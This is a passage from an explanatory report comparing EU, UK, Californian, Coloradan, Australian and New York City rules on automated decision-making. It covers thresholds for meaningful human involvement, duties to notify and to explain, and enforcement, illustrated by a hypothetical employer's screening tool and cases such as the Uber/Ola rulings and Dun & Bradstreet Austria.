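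The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* avoids the problem with broad wording. Its rules on automated decision-making technology cover any output that someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person. They exclude tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate or present information for human review. A program that condenses each CV to five lines would fall outside the law if it doesn't also score or rank the applicants. Yet a summary that leaves out an applicant's professional licence can ruin their chances just as a low score can, and a reviewer who reads only the summary won't notice the omission.

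One process can contain several decisions. A manager may interview the finalists and choose the new employee carefully, but that care does not benefit an applicant whom a screening tool had already rejected. The employer has to classify the rejection at screening separately from the final choice.

### Is the decision significant?

Under the GDPR and its UK counterpart, the general test is whether a decision has a legal or similarly serious effect. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and electronic recruiting without human intervention. The employer's rejections clearly meet this test.

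California and Colorado each list the areas their rules cover. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) finds in *A view from DC* that both lists include financial and lending services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Colorado adds insurance, essential government services and public benefits. California's rules apply to decisions to provide or deny something on its list. Colorado's definition of a "consequential decision" also includes prices and terms bad enough to exclude a person in practice, so a loan offer with a prohibitive interest rate can count.

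Colorado's law excludes low-stakes matters such as routine scheduling and customer service triage, so it covers a tool that picks who gets an interview but not one that picks the time.

Whether the law applies also depends on the size and type of organisation. California's rules bind only businesses covered by the state's privacy law. According to Zweifel-Keegan, these are businesses that have annual revenue above about $28 million, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's law has no minimum size and includes nonprofits, but it largely exempts hospitals and other bodies subject to the federal health privacy law, except as employers. A Colorado hospital is therefore mostly exempt when it ranks patients for treatment but fully covered when it ranks applicants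 for a nursing job.

The AI Act also uses a list, Annex III, which names high-risk uses such as filtering job applications, scoring creditworthiness and assessing eligibility for public benefits. A provider can take a listed system out of the high-risk category by documenting that it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. Systems that profile people, including the employer's tool, cannot be exempted this way. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things like people's behaviour or performance at work.

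### How much did a person contribute?

The GDPR does not define "solely". Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. After *SCHUFA*, it also matters how strongly that person draws on the score.

UK law now explicitly defines a solely automated decision as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement". The definition is in Article 22A of the UK GDPR, which also requires anyone applying this test to consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Articles 22A to 22D replaced the old Article 22 and have been in force since 5 February 2026. On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened a consultation on its interpretation, set out in the draft *Automated decision-making, including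 profiling* (2026).

The ICO had already applied the definition to hiring. In *Meaningful human involvement*, it considers whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. If that person applies the system's result without considering whether it is appropriate, the decision is solely automated. Managers and psychologists often help choose a screening tool's criteria and weights, but the ICO does not count this as involvement in later decisions, because it happens long before the tool assesses any particular applicant.

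California's rules apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Technology does this when a business relies on its output to make a significant decision without human involvement, as the rules define it. To count as involved, a reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, examine it alongside anything else relevant to the case, and be able to make or change the decision based on that examination.

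Colorado sets a much lower threshold. Its law covers technology that "materially influences" a decision. The output must be more than a *de minimis* (trivial) factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental and clerical uses don't count. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, complained that this threshold is significantly lower than California's.

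Suppose a reviewer sees that the tool scored an applicant 30 out of 100, reads the file for nine minutes, and rejects the applicant partly because of the score and partly because of gaps in the file. In the UK this is meaningful involvement. In California it is human involvement if the reviewer understands the score and is free to disagree with it. In the EU the decision is probably not solely automated, though the employer's case would be weaker if reviewers almost never departed from the score. In Colorado the law most likely applies, since the score was one of the reasons for the rejection.

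None of these tests directly measures whether the reviewer judged independently. The pathologists whom Rosbach and colleagues studied looked at each image themselves and would have passed California's test, but they still moved their estimates nearly halfway towards the AI's.

### Managers who glanced at the "red" candidates

The ICO examined how employers in Britain use automated recruitment tools. A typical tool analyses written applications or skills tests and scores each candidate for "fit", using weights the recruiter has set. Hiring managers then look at the scores on a dashboard and select people for the next stage. The evidence indicated that most employers were in practice making solely automated decisions, although they told the regulator that this was decision support because a manager made the selection.

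In an ICO case study, a tool labels each candidate red, amber or green, and a manager can also open the candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager has rubber-stamped the red rejections, which makes them solely automated decisions.

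Candidates labelled green in the same process may have received meaningful human involvement, since the manager weighed up their answers. The legal classification therefore applies to each decision about each candidate, and one system can produce both automated and non-automated decisions. The manager's attention also goes to the candidates who need it least, because those labelled green are likely to do well anyway, while a candidate wrongly labelled red depends on a manager opening the file.

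The ICO contrasts this with a recruiter who goes through every candidate's score and answers, has other material such as CVs, and then decides whom to reject. The rules on solely automated decisions don't cover that process. Employers may choose either arrangement, but an employer that leaves the rejections to the tool must provide the legal safeguards, which include information about the decision and a way to contest it.

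The findings come from the regulator's discussions with employers and don't show what share of British employers work this way. An employer's own description of its process is weak evidence, because the firms could not consistently demonstrate how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

A Dutch court had taken a similar view of nominal review three years earlier, in cases that drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola brought with their union's support. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software detected signs of fraud, which the drivers denied. Uber replied that the software only raised a signal, that employees on a risk team in Kraków then investigated, and that two of them had to agree before it closed an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted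 this explanation and held that the closures were not solely automated.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. Uber had not made clear what the employees contributed in these cases, or what qualifications and knowledge they had. Nobody on the team had spoken to the drivers before the company cut off their income. The court found that human involvement in the closures was little more than symbolic, and that Article 22 therefore applied.

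In related rulings, the court found automated decisions in how Uber assigned rides and set prices, and in how Ola made deductions from drivers' pay and scored their probability of fraud. A single ride or deduction has a small effect, but together they determine what a driver earns. An organisation that looks only for obvious decisions, such as dismissals, may overlook automated ones that happen hundreds of times a week.

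Uber described a procedure in its defence, but the Court of Appeal wanted to know what Uber's employees had done in these particular drivers' cases. The hypothetical employer would face the same difficulty, because its policy requires reviewers to read each file but its log shows 1,500 cases in which they did not.

### The employer's 2,000 rejections

The table shows how each law would apply to the employer if it had applicants in all of these places and were large enough for California's rules to cover it. The entries for laws that don't apply yet also depend on the reviewers continuing to work in the same way.

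| Law | Threshold | 1,500 rejections, file unopened | 500 rejections, file opened | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, which can include a score on which the decision draws strongly | Automated | Automated if the reviewers drew strongly on the score | 25 May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | No meaningful human involvement | Automated | Not automated if the reviewers weighed the file and could change the result | 5 February 2026 |
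| California's privacy rules | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Automated | Outside the rules if the reviewers meet all three parts of the definition | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Output materially influences the decision | Covered | Probably covered, unless the output was a trivial factor | 1 January 2027, with enforcement paused |
| EU AI Act | High-risk use | Covered | Covered | 2 December 2027 |

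The result for the 1,500 unopened files is the same in every row. A reviewer who sees only the recommendation has nothing else to analyse, so the employer fails California's test even if that reviewer is experienced and has full authority to overturn it. Whether the tool was right makes no difference. If its errors are spread evenly, about 1,350 of these rejections were sound and 150 were wrong, but all 1,500 count as automated decisions.

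The other 500 need a closer look, because a log that records only clicks doesn't show whether a reviewer considered a file or only opened it. The employer would want to know how long each file stayed open and whether the reviewer's note mentions anything that is in the file but not in the tool's output. It should also ask how often reviewers changed the result after reading. If about 50 of the 500 results were probably wrong and reviewers overturned none, the employer would find it hard to argue that they had weighed the evidence.

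The 500 applicants whom the tool did not recommend rejecting went forward without any human check. Those results are automated too, but they are less likely to count as significant under European law, because the applicants are still under consideration and a person will decide about them later. Colorado's duty to give notice beforehand doesn't depend on the outcome. The AI Act applies to the tool as a whole, and so to all 2,500 applicants.

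### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

A threshold based on human involvement gives organisations a reason to add a person mainly to keep the decision outside the rules. Reviewing the 1,500 files properly would take 225 hours a month at 9 minutes each, while confirming them at 20 seconds each takes a little over 8 hours. If nobody examines the log, the employer can save about 217 hours a month and still describe its process in nearly the same legal terms.

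UK survey figures are at least consistent with this. According to the draft impact assessment in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024. Among large firms the figure was 10%. The regulator says many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics" because the legal term applies only where there is no meaningful human involvement. It infers that automated decisions are rare because many systems keep some human involvement, not because firms avoid automation.

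The recruitment findings give good reason to doubt that inference. Most of the employers in that inquiry also thought they were using decision support, but the evidence suggested their decisions were automated. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 human resources and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely. The two surveys asked different people different questions, and Zinc sells services to recruiters, so the 37% can't simply replace the 1%. But firms that misclassify their own decisions will report too few automated ones, and no survey based on their answers can correct for that.

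In finance, the share of AI applications that count as automated depends heavily on the definition. The ICO reports that 55% of AI applications in UK financial firms involved automated decision-making in 2024, but only 2% of such uses were fully autonomous. Most of the rest involve a person at some point, though the survey doesn't measure how many of those people ever change a result.

There is still a case for rewarding human involvement. A competent person who reads every file can prevent harm that a notice or explanation would only describe, and the ICO accepts that meaningful involvement can itself be a safeguard if it covers every candidate. If the law took no account of human review, employers would have less reason to pay for a good reviewer.

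Outsiders can rarely tell whether a reviewer assessed a case or simply approved the tool's output. When an employer misclassifies an automated decision as a human one, applicants do not receive the notice that might have led them to discover the error. An applicant who was never told about the tool has no reason to ask how long a reviewer spent on the file. Regulators can demand the logs, but they inspect few organisations.

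The consequences of mislabelling a decision also differ between the EU and the UK. In the EU, significant decisions that are solely automated are unlawful unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An employer with a nominal reviewer may therefore have made its 1,500 decisions unlawfully. The UK's 2026 reform replaced most of that prohibition with safeguards and set tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. British employers have less need to pretend that a person decides, because they can openly let the tool decide and then meet the duties that follow.

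### The dispute over Colorado's draft rules

Colorado's lower threshold was meant to cover tools that shape a decision without replacing the person who makes it. How well it does so depends on rules that the state's attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions of the standard for comment in August 2026.

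Under both versions, an output such as a score or a recommendation is presumed to have influenced the decision if it concerned the individual, the decision-maker saw it or received information it had screened, and the outcome was consistent with it. *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, an analysis by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, gives the example of a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top. The deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence, but the two versions differ in what that evidence has to show.

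Under Standard 1, a factor is *de minimis* only if its effect on the outcome was trifling or incidental, not merely because another factor mattered more. The deployer can show that an output's effect was *de minimis* by showing, for instance, that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgement before the output was available, or never saw it. The deployer can also show that the result came from a previously documented and consistently applied cut-off, such as a minimum grade average.

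Under Standard 2, a factor can be *de minimis* if other information played a significantly larger role. The deployer has to show that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information, reached an outcome consistent with it, and had the authority and subject knowledge to decide.

The reviewer who saw a score of 30 and then read the file for nine minutes shows how much these standards differ. Under Standard 1, the employer would struggle to show that the decision falls outside the act, because the reviewer knew the score from the start and it had more than a trifling effect. Under Standard 2, the employer could argue that the file mattered much more than the score, and the decision would fall outside the act if that argument succeeded. A conscientious review could therefore free the employer from the duties, which would give employers with nominal reviewers an incentive to make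 their reviews look conscientious.

By October the attorney general's interim draft had adopted Standard 2. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, welcomed that choice but still objected to the presumption. Writing for the Chamber, Crenshaw (2026) argues that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer triggers it simply by agreeing with the tool, even on independent grounds. He says the rule "penalizes accuracy" and weakens the incentive to carry out human review at all. The Chamber wants the attorney general to drop consistency with the outcome from the test and rely on the reviewer's authority, knowledge and independent work. It also wants confirmation that fixed cut-offs set by people are not covered technology.

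SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, also asked for a standard based on human involvement. In its view, a system that only sorts cases for a person to review does not materially influence the decision.

Consumer groups think the draft is too weak. EPIC, a privacy research centre in Washington, submitted comments with two other organisations and testified at the hearing on 26 October. It called the rules a positive step but warned that deployers could use several provisions to evade responsibility.

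The Chamber is right that agreement alone proves nothing, and the presumption would apply to all of the employer's sound rejections. But a presumption just determines who has to produce the evidence, and only the employer has the logs and the reviewers' notes.

Research on anchoring supports requiring the kind of evidence in Standard 1. The score cannot influence a judgement that the reviewer records before seeing it, but it may influence a later one, even if the reviewer also reads a great deal of other material. However, a reviewer scoring 2,000 applicants blind has to give each one full attention, which removes much of the reason for buying the tool. Standard 2 is more practical, but a process can meet it by appearing independent, without evidence that it was.

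### Paused enforcement and pending changes

Colorado's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general cannot yet enforce it. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the state's earlier AI law, and the US government joined the case on xAI's side. The parties agreed to pause enforcement, and *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026) put the pause into effect on 27 April. The order also covers any replacement for the earlier law passed in the same legislative session, which includes SB 26-189.

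The order gives xAI 28 days after the state adopts final rules to ask for a preliminary injunction. The attorney general may not investigate or penalise violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. For example, if the state adopts its rules on 18 December 2026, xAI has until 15 January to file. If the court then rules on 1 March, the attorney general may not investigate or penalise violations that occur up to 15 March, even if the state wins.

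The Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general sole power to enforce the act's duties on disclosure and review, so applicants can't enforce them in the meantime. They can still sue under the state's discrimination laws over a decision that such a tool materially influenced. The pause also doesn't change what the act requires from 1 January. Business groups wanted more certainty, and Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the start of the obligations.

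The UK's ICO intends to withdraw its older guidance once it finishes the new version, which will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. An organisation that builds its process around the March draft should check the draft's details against the final text before relying on them.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to restate Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of circumstances that permit solely automated decisions. The proposal would also make clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Employers and lenders would find automation easier to justify. But the proposal keeps the word "solely", so people could still dispute whether a decision counts as solely automated when a human reviews it only nominally. The present wording applies until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a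 new one.

A 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed the rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers Articles 6 to 27, including the requirement to design systems for human oversight (Article 14) and the duties of deployers (Article 26). It does not affect the GDPR, so the employer's 1,500 unread rejections are already automated decisions under EU law.

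## Telling people that a system will be used

In June the invented employer rejected 1,500 of its 2,500 applicants without anyone opening their files. Some laws would require the employer to give applicants only a one-sentence warning about its screening tool, while others would require it to explain how the tool works and what the reviewers do. The laws also differ on whether the employer must give applicants the notice directly or may publish it for them to find.

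### Privacy notices in the EU and the UK

Article 13 of the GDPR applies when an organisation collects personal data directly from someone, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, for instance from a credit agency. Both require general privacy information, such as why the organisation wants the data and how long it will keep it. An organisation that makes significant decisions solely by automated means must also say so, give meaningful information about the logic involved, and explain what the decision could mean for the person. Article 13 requires all this when the organisation collects the data, while Article 14 allows up to a month. The UK has kept the same rules.

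The ICO's draft guidance *What rights do people have?* (2026) warns against technical accounts of algorithms or code. It recommends describing what information the system uses, why that information matters, how the system processes it and how the result may affect the person. In its example, an online retailer tells customers when they sign up that it will look at their past behaviour and transactions and run a soft credit check before offering credit. The retailer links to more detail and later shows short messages when a purchase will affect the credit terms.

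Employers in Britain have often fallen short of this. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) examined recruitment at more than 30 employers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. In a case study in the ICO's *Transparency and safeguards*, an employer's privacy policy lists candidates' rights but says only that screening "may be automated". The ICO considers this insufficient because candidates can't tell whether a tool will make decisions about them, which tool it is or how it works. In another case study, a notice states that the employer makes automated decisions and links to a form for contesting them, but the employer never directs candidates to the notice while they are applying.

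Some employers sent candidates to the tool provider's privacy policy instead of their own. Candidates may learn from it how the provider's scoring method works, but not that a particular employer rejects everyone below a certain score. The ICO also found little meaningful information about the logic of the tools, and saw no employers telling candidates how accurate the tools were.

The ICO recognises that a detailed notice might help candidates game the system, and that employers have to balance this risk against openness. But it says a notice can cover how the employer uses the tool, how accurate it is and what safeguards exist without helping candidates cheat. The invented employer would reveal little by saying that its tool compares each CV with the job's requirements, since applicants already try to show they meet them. Publishing the tool's exact weights would be riskier.

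### The AI Act's two duties to inform

The GDPR requires organisations to give people extra information about an automated decision only if the decision is solely automated. The AI Act's duty is broader. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must inform people if a listed high-risk system makes or assists in making decisions about them. Once this duty applies in December 2027, the employer will have to tell applicants about the tool even if its reviewers read every file.

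However, Article 26 requires the employer to tell applicants only that they are subject to the system, and doesn't specify when or how. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 93 Notification and information of persons by the deployer*, which is part of the act's preamble, says the information should also include the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but does not create duties by itself, so an employer could argue that one sentence disclosing the system's use is enough.

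Article 26 also requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. This duty would apply if the employer later used the tool to rank its own staff for promotion. According to *Recital 92* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the act leaves existing duties to inform or consult workers in place. A union that hears about a promotion tool before its launch can ask for changes on behalf of everyone affected, which a single job applicant can rarely do.

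### California's pre-use notice and opt-out

California has the most detailed rules on what a notice must contain. The state privacy agency's regulations, CPPA (2026), require a business to present a "Pre-use Notice" prominently, at or before the point when it collects the information that its automated decision tool will process. If the business already holds the information for another purpose, it must give the notice before processing that information with the tool. The notice must name the specific decision, so "to make a significant decision" is too generic.

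The business must also explain in plain language what kind of output the tool produces, which categories of personal information affect that output and how the business uses it. If someone takes part in the process without meeting the state's definition of human involvement, the notice must describe that person's role. To describe the role accurately, the employer in June would state that a reviewer confirms most recommended rejections without opening the file. A business may leave out trade secrets and details that would weaken its defences against fraud.

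National Law Review's *California Finalizes Groundbreaking Regulations on AI, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity* (2025) points out that the final rules dropped a requirement to explain the tool's logic in this notice. People can still get that explanation on request, and the notice must tell them how to ask for it.

Californians can generally opt out of the technology, and the notice must explain what happens to those who do. A business must offer at least two ways to opt out, not counting a cookie banner, and cannot make people create an account to do so. But it may refuse opt-outs altogether if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

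A separate exception covers hiring. An employer need not offer an opt-out if it uses the tool solely to assess how well applicants could do the job, and if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The notice must identify the exception. National Law Review warns that employers may lose the exception if they also use the tool to look for fraud or identity theft. The hypothetical employer has little evidence that its tool works, as the exception requires, because it doesn't know how many of the tool's recommendations are wrong.

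### Colorado's notice at the point of interaction

Colorado requires much less at this stage. Before using a covered tool, a deployer must give people clear and conspicuous notice that it used or will use the tool in a decision affecting them, with instructions for getting more information. Deployers can do this through a prominent public notice, such as a link near where people apply. The notice must be reasonably accessible to people with disabilities and people with limited English.

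Hospitals can be even vaguer with patients. Hospitals subject to the federal health privacy law need only give a general notice that they use "advanced technologies", and they may include it in their other notices about patients' rights. A patient who reads such a notice will not learn whether the technology schedules appointments or decides who gets treatment first.

The law firm Morrison Foerster contrasts California, where people can opt out and ask about a tool whatever the result, with Colorado, where people have rights after an unfavourable decision. The firm also notes that Colorado's 2026 law dropped the earlier law's requirements to carry out impact assessments and take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado therefore relies more on disclosure than it would have under the earlier law.

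### Australia's new privacy-policy duty

Australia will soon require organisations to disclose their use of automated decision making in a document that applicants may never open. The *Consultation on guidance for transparency in automated decision making*, from the national privacy regulator, the OAIC, confirms that the duty starts on 10 December 2026. It applies when an organisation covered by the Privacy Act arranges for a computer program to use personal information to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making one. The duty covers only decisions that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect a person's rights or interests.

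According to Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making*, the privacy policy must list the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds to which they contribute substantially and directly. An Australian employer would therefore have to disclose a screening tool even if a person made the final decision, and would have to work out which of the two categories each kind of decision falls into. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that ordinary software counts too.

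The duty covers decisions made after it starts, even if the organisation collected the data earlier, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*. For example, an employer that receives applications in November and screens them on 15 December needs an updated policy. The OAIC released guidance on 30 September, which gave organisations about ten weeks to apply it before the duty starts (*New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making*, 2026).

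| Law | Audience | Timing | Contents | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR and UK GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | People whose data the organisation uses | At collection, or within a month if the data come from elsewhere | For solely automated significant decisions: their existence, the logic involved, their significance and likely consequences | Clear and plain, usually in a privacy notice |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | People subject to a listed high-risk system; workers and their representatives | Before use for workers; unspecified for others | That the system applies to them; the preamble adds its purpose, type of decision and the right to an explanation | Unspecified |
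| California | Consumers, including applicants and employees | At or before collection, or before a new use of existing data | Specific purpose, how the tool works, type and use of output, role of any nominal reviewer, opt-out or exception, right of access, ban on retaliation | Prominent, in the business's usual channel |
| Colorado | Consumers, including applicants and employees | Before use | That the deployer used or will use the tool, and how to learn more | Conspicuous; a public notice or link near the interaction is enough |
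| Australia | Anyone who opens the privacy policy | In the policy from 10 December 2026 | Kinds of data, kinds of decisions made by programs alone, kinds to which programs contribute substantially and directly | Privacy policy |

### A notice for the invented employer

Suppose the employer's application form says, "We may use technology to improve our processes." This would be true even if the employer used only a spell-checker, and it gives an applicant no reason to act. The left-hand column below contains a notice the employer could put on the form instead, based on how it worked in June and written for UK applicants. The notice would appear alongside the general privacy information.

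| Specific notice | What the vague sentence leaves out |
|---|---|
| "We use a screening tool from another company to help choose which applicants to reject at the first stage." | Whether there is a tool at all, and that it affects who gets a job and not just office administration |
| "The tool compares your CV and your answers on this form with the job's requirements." | What information counts, and so what is worth checking before sending |
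| "If it recommends rejecting you, we usually do so without anyone reading your file." | That a covering letter explaining a career break may have no reader |
| "We have not yet measured how often its recommendations are wrong." | That the employer cannot vouch for the tool's accuracy |
| "If you need an adjustment because of a disability, contact our recruitment team before you apply." | How to deal with a problem while there is still time |
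| "If we reject you, you can send us more information, contest the decision and ask a person to decide again. We will tell you how in our reply." | That a rejection need not be final |

Few employers would be happy to publish the third and fourth lines, but the employer can change either one by changing what it does. If the reviewers go back to reading every file, the employer can say so in the third line, and if it tests the tool, it can replace the fourth with a figure. A notice doesn't make the practice lawful. In the EU, the employer would still need one of the permitted grounds for solely automated decisions. In California, the notice would also have to include the right of access, the ban on retaliation, and either an opt-out or the exception the employer relies on.

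### Publishing to everyone

A notice reaches people who are already dealing with an organisation, while a public register also lets journalists, researchers and campaigners see what systems exist, including ones that have never been used on them. No law discussed above requires the invented employer to register its tool, though it could publish the details voluntarily. Public bodies increasingly have to register their systems. For instance, Article 26 of the AI Act bars a public authority from using a high-risk system that it finds is missing from the EU's database.

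The UK government has its own format, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. A record opens with a short description of the tool and a contact address. A longer section covers the team and any outside supplier responsible, why the body uses the tool, how staff use its output, the model, the data, the risks and any impact assessments. Since 2024, central departments and arm's-length bodies have had to publish records for tools that significantly influence decisions with public effect or interact directly with the public. This requirement includes tools that only support decisions, so having an official confirm each output does not in itself exempt a department.

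The register filled slowly and held only 33 records in January 2025, according to *Use of AI in Government* (House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, 2025). By November, according to the ICO, it listed more than 100 systems, including tools for detecting welfare fraud and prioritising tax investigations. This is progress, but nobody can say what share of the government's tools the register covers without a complete inventory of them.

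The Dutch government opened its public Algorithm Register in December 2022. The Netherlands Court of Audit could estimate how much the register left out because it made its own inventory. For *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024), it asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they used or were testing. They reported 433, of which about 5% were in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. Some of the missing systems were experiments or internal tools that did not directly affect citizens, so the 5% figure overstates the problem. Still, anyone relying on the register would have missed most of the AI in use.

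### Compliance in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 on automated hiring tools leaves employers to decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers using a covered tool to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. At least ten business days before using the tool, they must also tell candidates who live in the city that they will use it and which qualifications or characteristics it will assess.

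In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search for employers' audits and notices much as a job applicant would. Of the 391 employers they checked, 18 had posted an audit (4.6%) and 13 had posted a notice (3.3%).

These percentages are not compliance rates, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies solely on the output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets this test, and it doesn't have to publish a decision that the tool falls outside the law. An outsider who finds nothing on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer has no tool, has a tool the law doesn't cover, or is breaking the law.

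The true compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool, which the researchers had no way to find out. The 18 audits would mean that 45% complied with the duty to publish one if 40 employers used such a tool, but only 6% if 300 did. In March, the invented employer could have argued that its reviewers gave the file more weight than the tool's recommendation, and posted nothing. That argument would have failed by June, but nothing on the employer's website would have shown the change.

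The same discretion may affect which audits the public sees. Nearly all the posted audits showed impact ratios above 0.8. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, and American regulators commonly treat a figure below 0.8 as a warning sign. The tools may be that fair, but an employer with a worse result has more reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply or to stop using the tool.

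The British employers who classed their tools as decision support made a similar judgement. The ICO thinks this is probably why they had not put the safeguards for automated decisions in place.

Weak enforcement made it easier for New York's employers to stay silent. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, the New York State Comptroller's office (2025) audited the city department responsible for the law. The department relied mainly on complaints, but had received two about hiring tools in two years. The city's helpline failed to correctly route three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about such tools. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

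The word "potential" matters because the auditors were also unsure which tools the law covered. But both reviews looked at the same companies, so the difference between one and 17 is due more to how the reviewers checked than to what the employers did. Waiting for complaints is a particularly poor way to enforce a notice duty, because candidates who never receive a notice rarely know they have anything to complain about.

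### Whether anyone reads notices

Many people ignore notices. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network. 74% skipped its privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to hand over their first-born child. Job applicants may pay more attention because they have more at stake, but those who need the job will probably apply whatever the notice says.

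British employers almost always told the ICO that rejected candidates rarely query a decision. Candidates may not read notices, but many of these employers had never clearly disclosed that they used an automated tool. The ICO says it can't tell from its evidence why so few candidates query decisions.

Journalists and unions also read such documents, and can act for people who don't. *The Guardian* reported in November 2024 that no Whitehall department had registered an AI system since the government made its recording standard mandatory. A union supported the Uber and Ola drivers who won in court in Amsterdam, and workers' representatives will receive their own information under the AI Act.

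Regulators also check what organisations tell people. *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure* (Neely, 2026) describes a sweep in which the OAIC reviewed the privacy policies of about 60 organisations, including pharmacies and car rental firms, and found that a significant proportion did not comply. An organisation whose policy lacks the required contents can now face a penalty of up to A$66,000, even if nobody complains or suffers harm. The OAIC (2026) announced the first infringement and compliance notices under its new powers on 3 December, a week before the duty on automated decisions was due to start.

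These readers are a partial answer to the objection, because they can get a bad practice changed, but usually too late for the applicant who needed an adjustment last month. They can easily check whether a notice complies with the law, but they need access to logs or staff to check whether it is accurate. A specific notice at least gives them a claim to check. If the employer had promised that a person reads every file, they could use its June log to show that the promise was false in 1,500 cases. "We may use technology to improve our processes" is too vague for any log to disprove.

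An employer can write for both groups of readers by putting the facts an applicant can act on beside the "submit" button and linking to the rest. Beside the button, the invented employer would say that the tool may lead to a rejection without anyone reading the file, and explain how to ask for an adjustment first. Data sources, accuracy figures and the reviewers' exact role can go on the linked page, where a union or regulator will look for them.

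## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her creditworthiness as too low. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the company that made the assessment, gave her a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), this information suggested that her credit standing was very good. It therefore did not explain the low rating that led to the refusal.

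In 2019 an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving CK meaningful information about the logic involved in the automated decision, or at least by not adequately explaining why it couldn't. The city of Vienna then declined to enforce that ruling because it thought the company had done enough, although the company had told CK nothing new. CK sued again, and the Vienna administrative court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the company had to provide.

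### What the court required

The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of how an automated decision works and of its result. The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, clearly enough for that person to understand which data it used. It has this duty even if the system is complex. People also have a right to contest these decisions, and the Court reasoned that they can't do so effectively without understanding the reasons for them.

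Handing over a complex formula is not enough, and neither is describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Vienna court's expert had proposed a much more technical minimum that included CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check hers for consistency. Most customers could not have used this material to audit the score, though a statistician could have.

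The ruling suggests a simpler approach for profiling. A national court may find it enough for the organisation to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a company might say that an applicant would have passed with two more years at the same address.

The word "actually" was important for CK because it meant the company had to explain any difference between its real profiling and the "equal weighting" it had described to her. Her right to check the underlying data comes from a different part of Article 15, which lets people see the personal data an organisation holds about them. Someone who wants to challenge a score will often need both the explanation and the data, because a score can be clearly explained and still be based on incorrect information, such as a wrong address.

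This right covers solely automated decisions. Since *SCHUFA*, these include scores that a lender relies on heavily. At the hypothetical employer, the right would cover at least the 1,500 applicants whose files nobody opened.

### Who decides what is a trade secret

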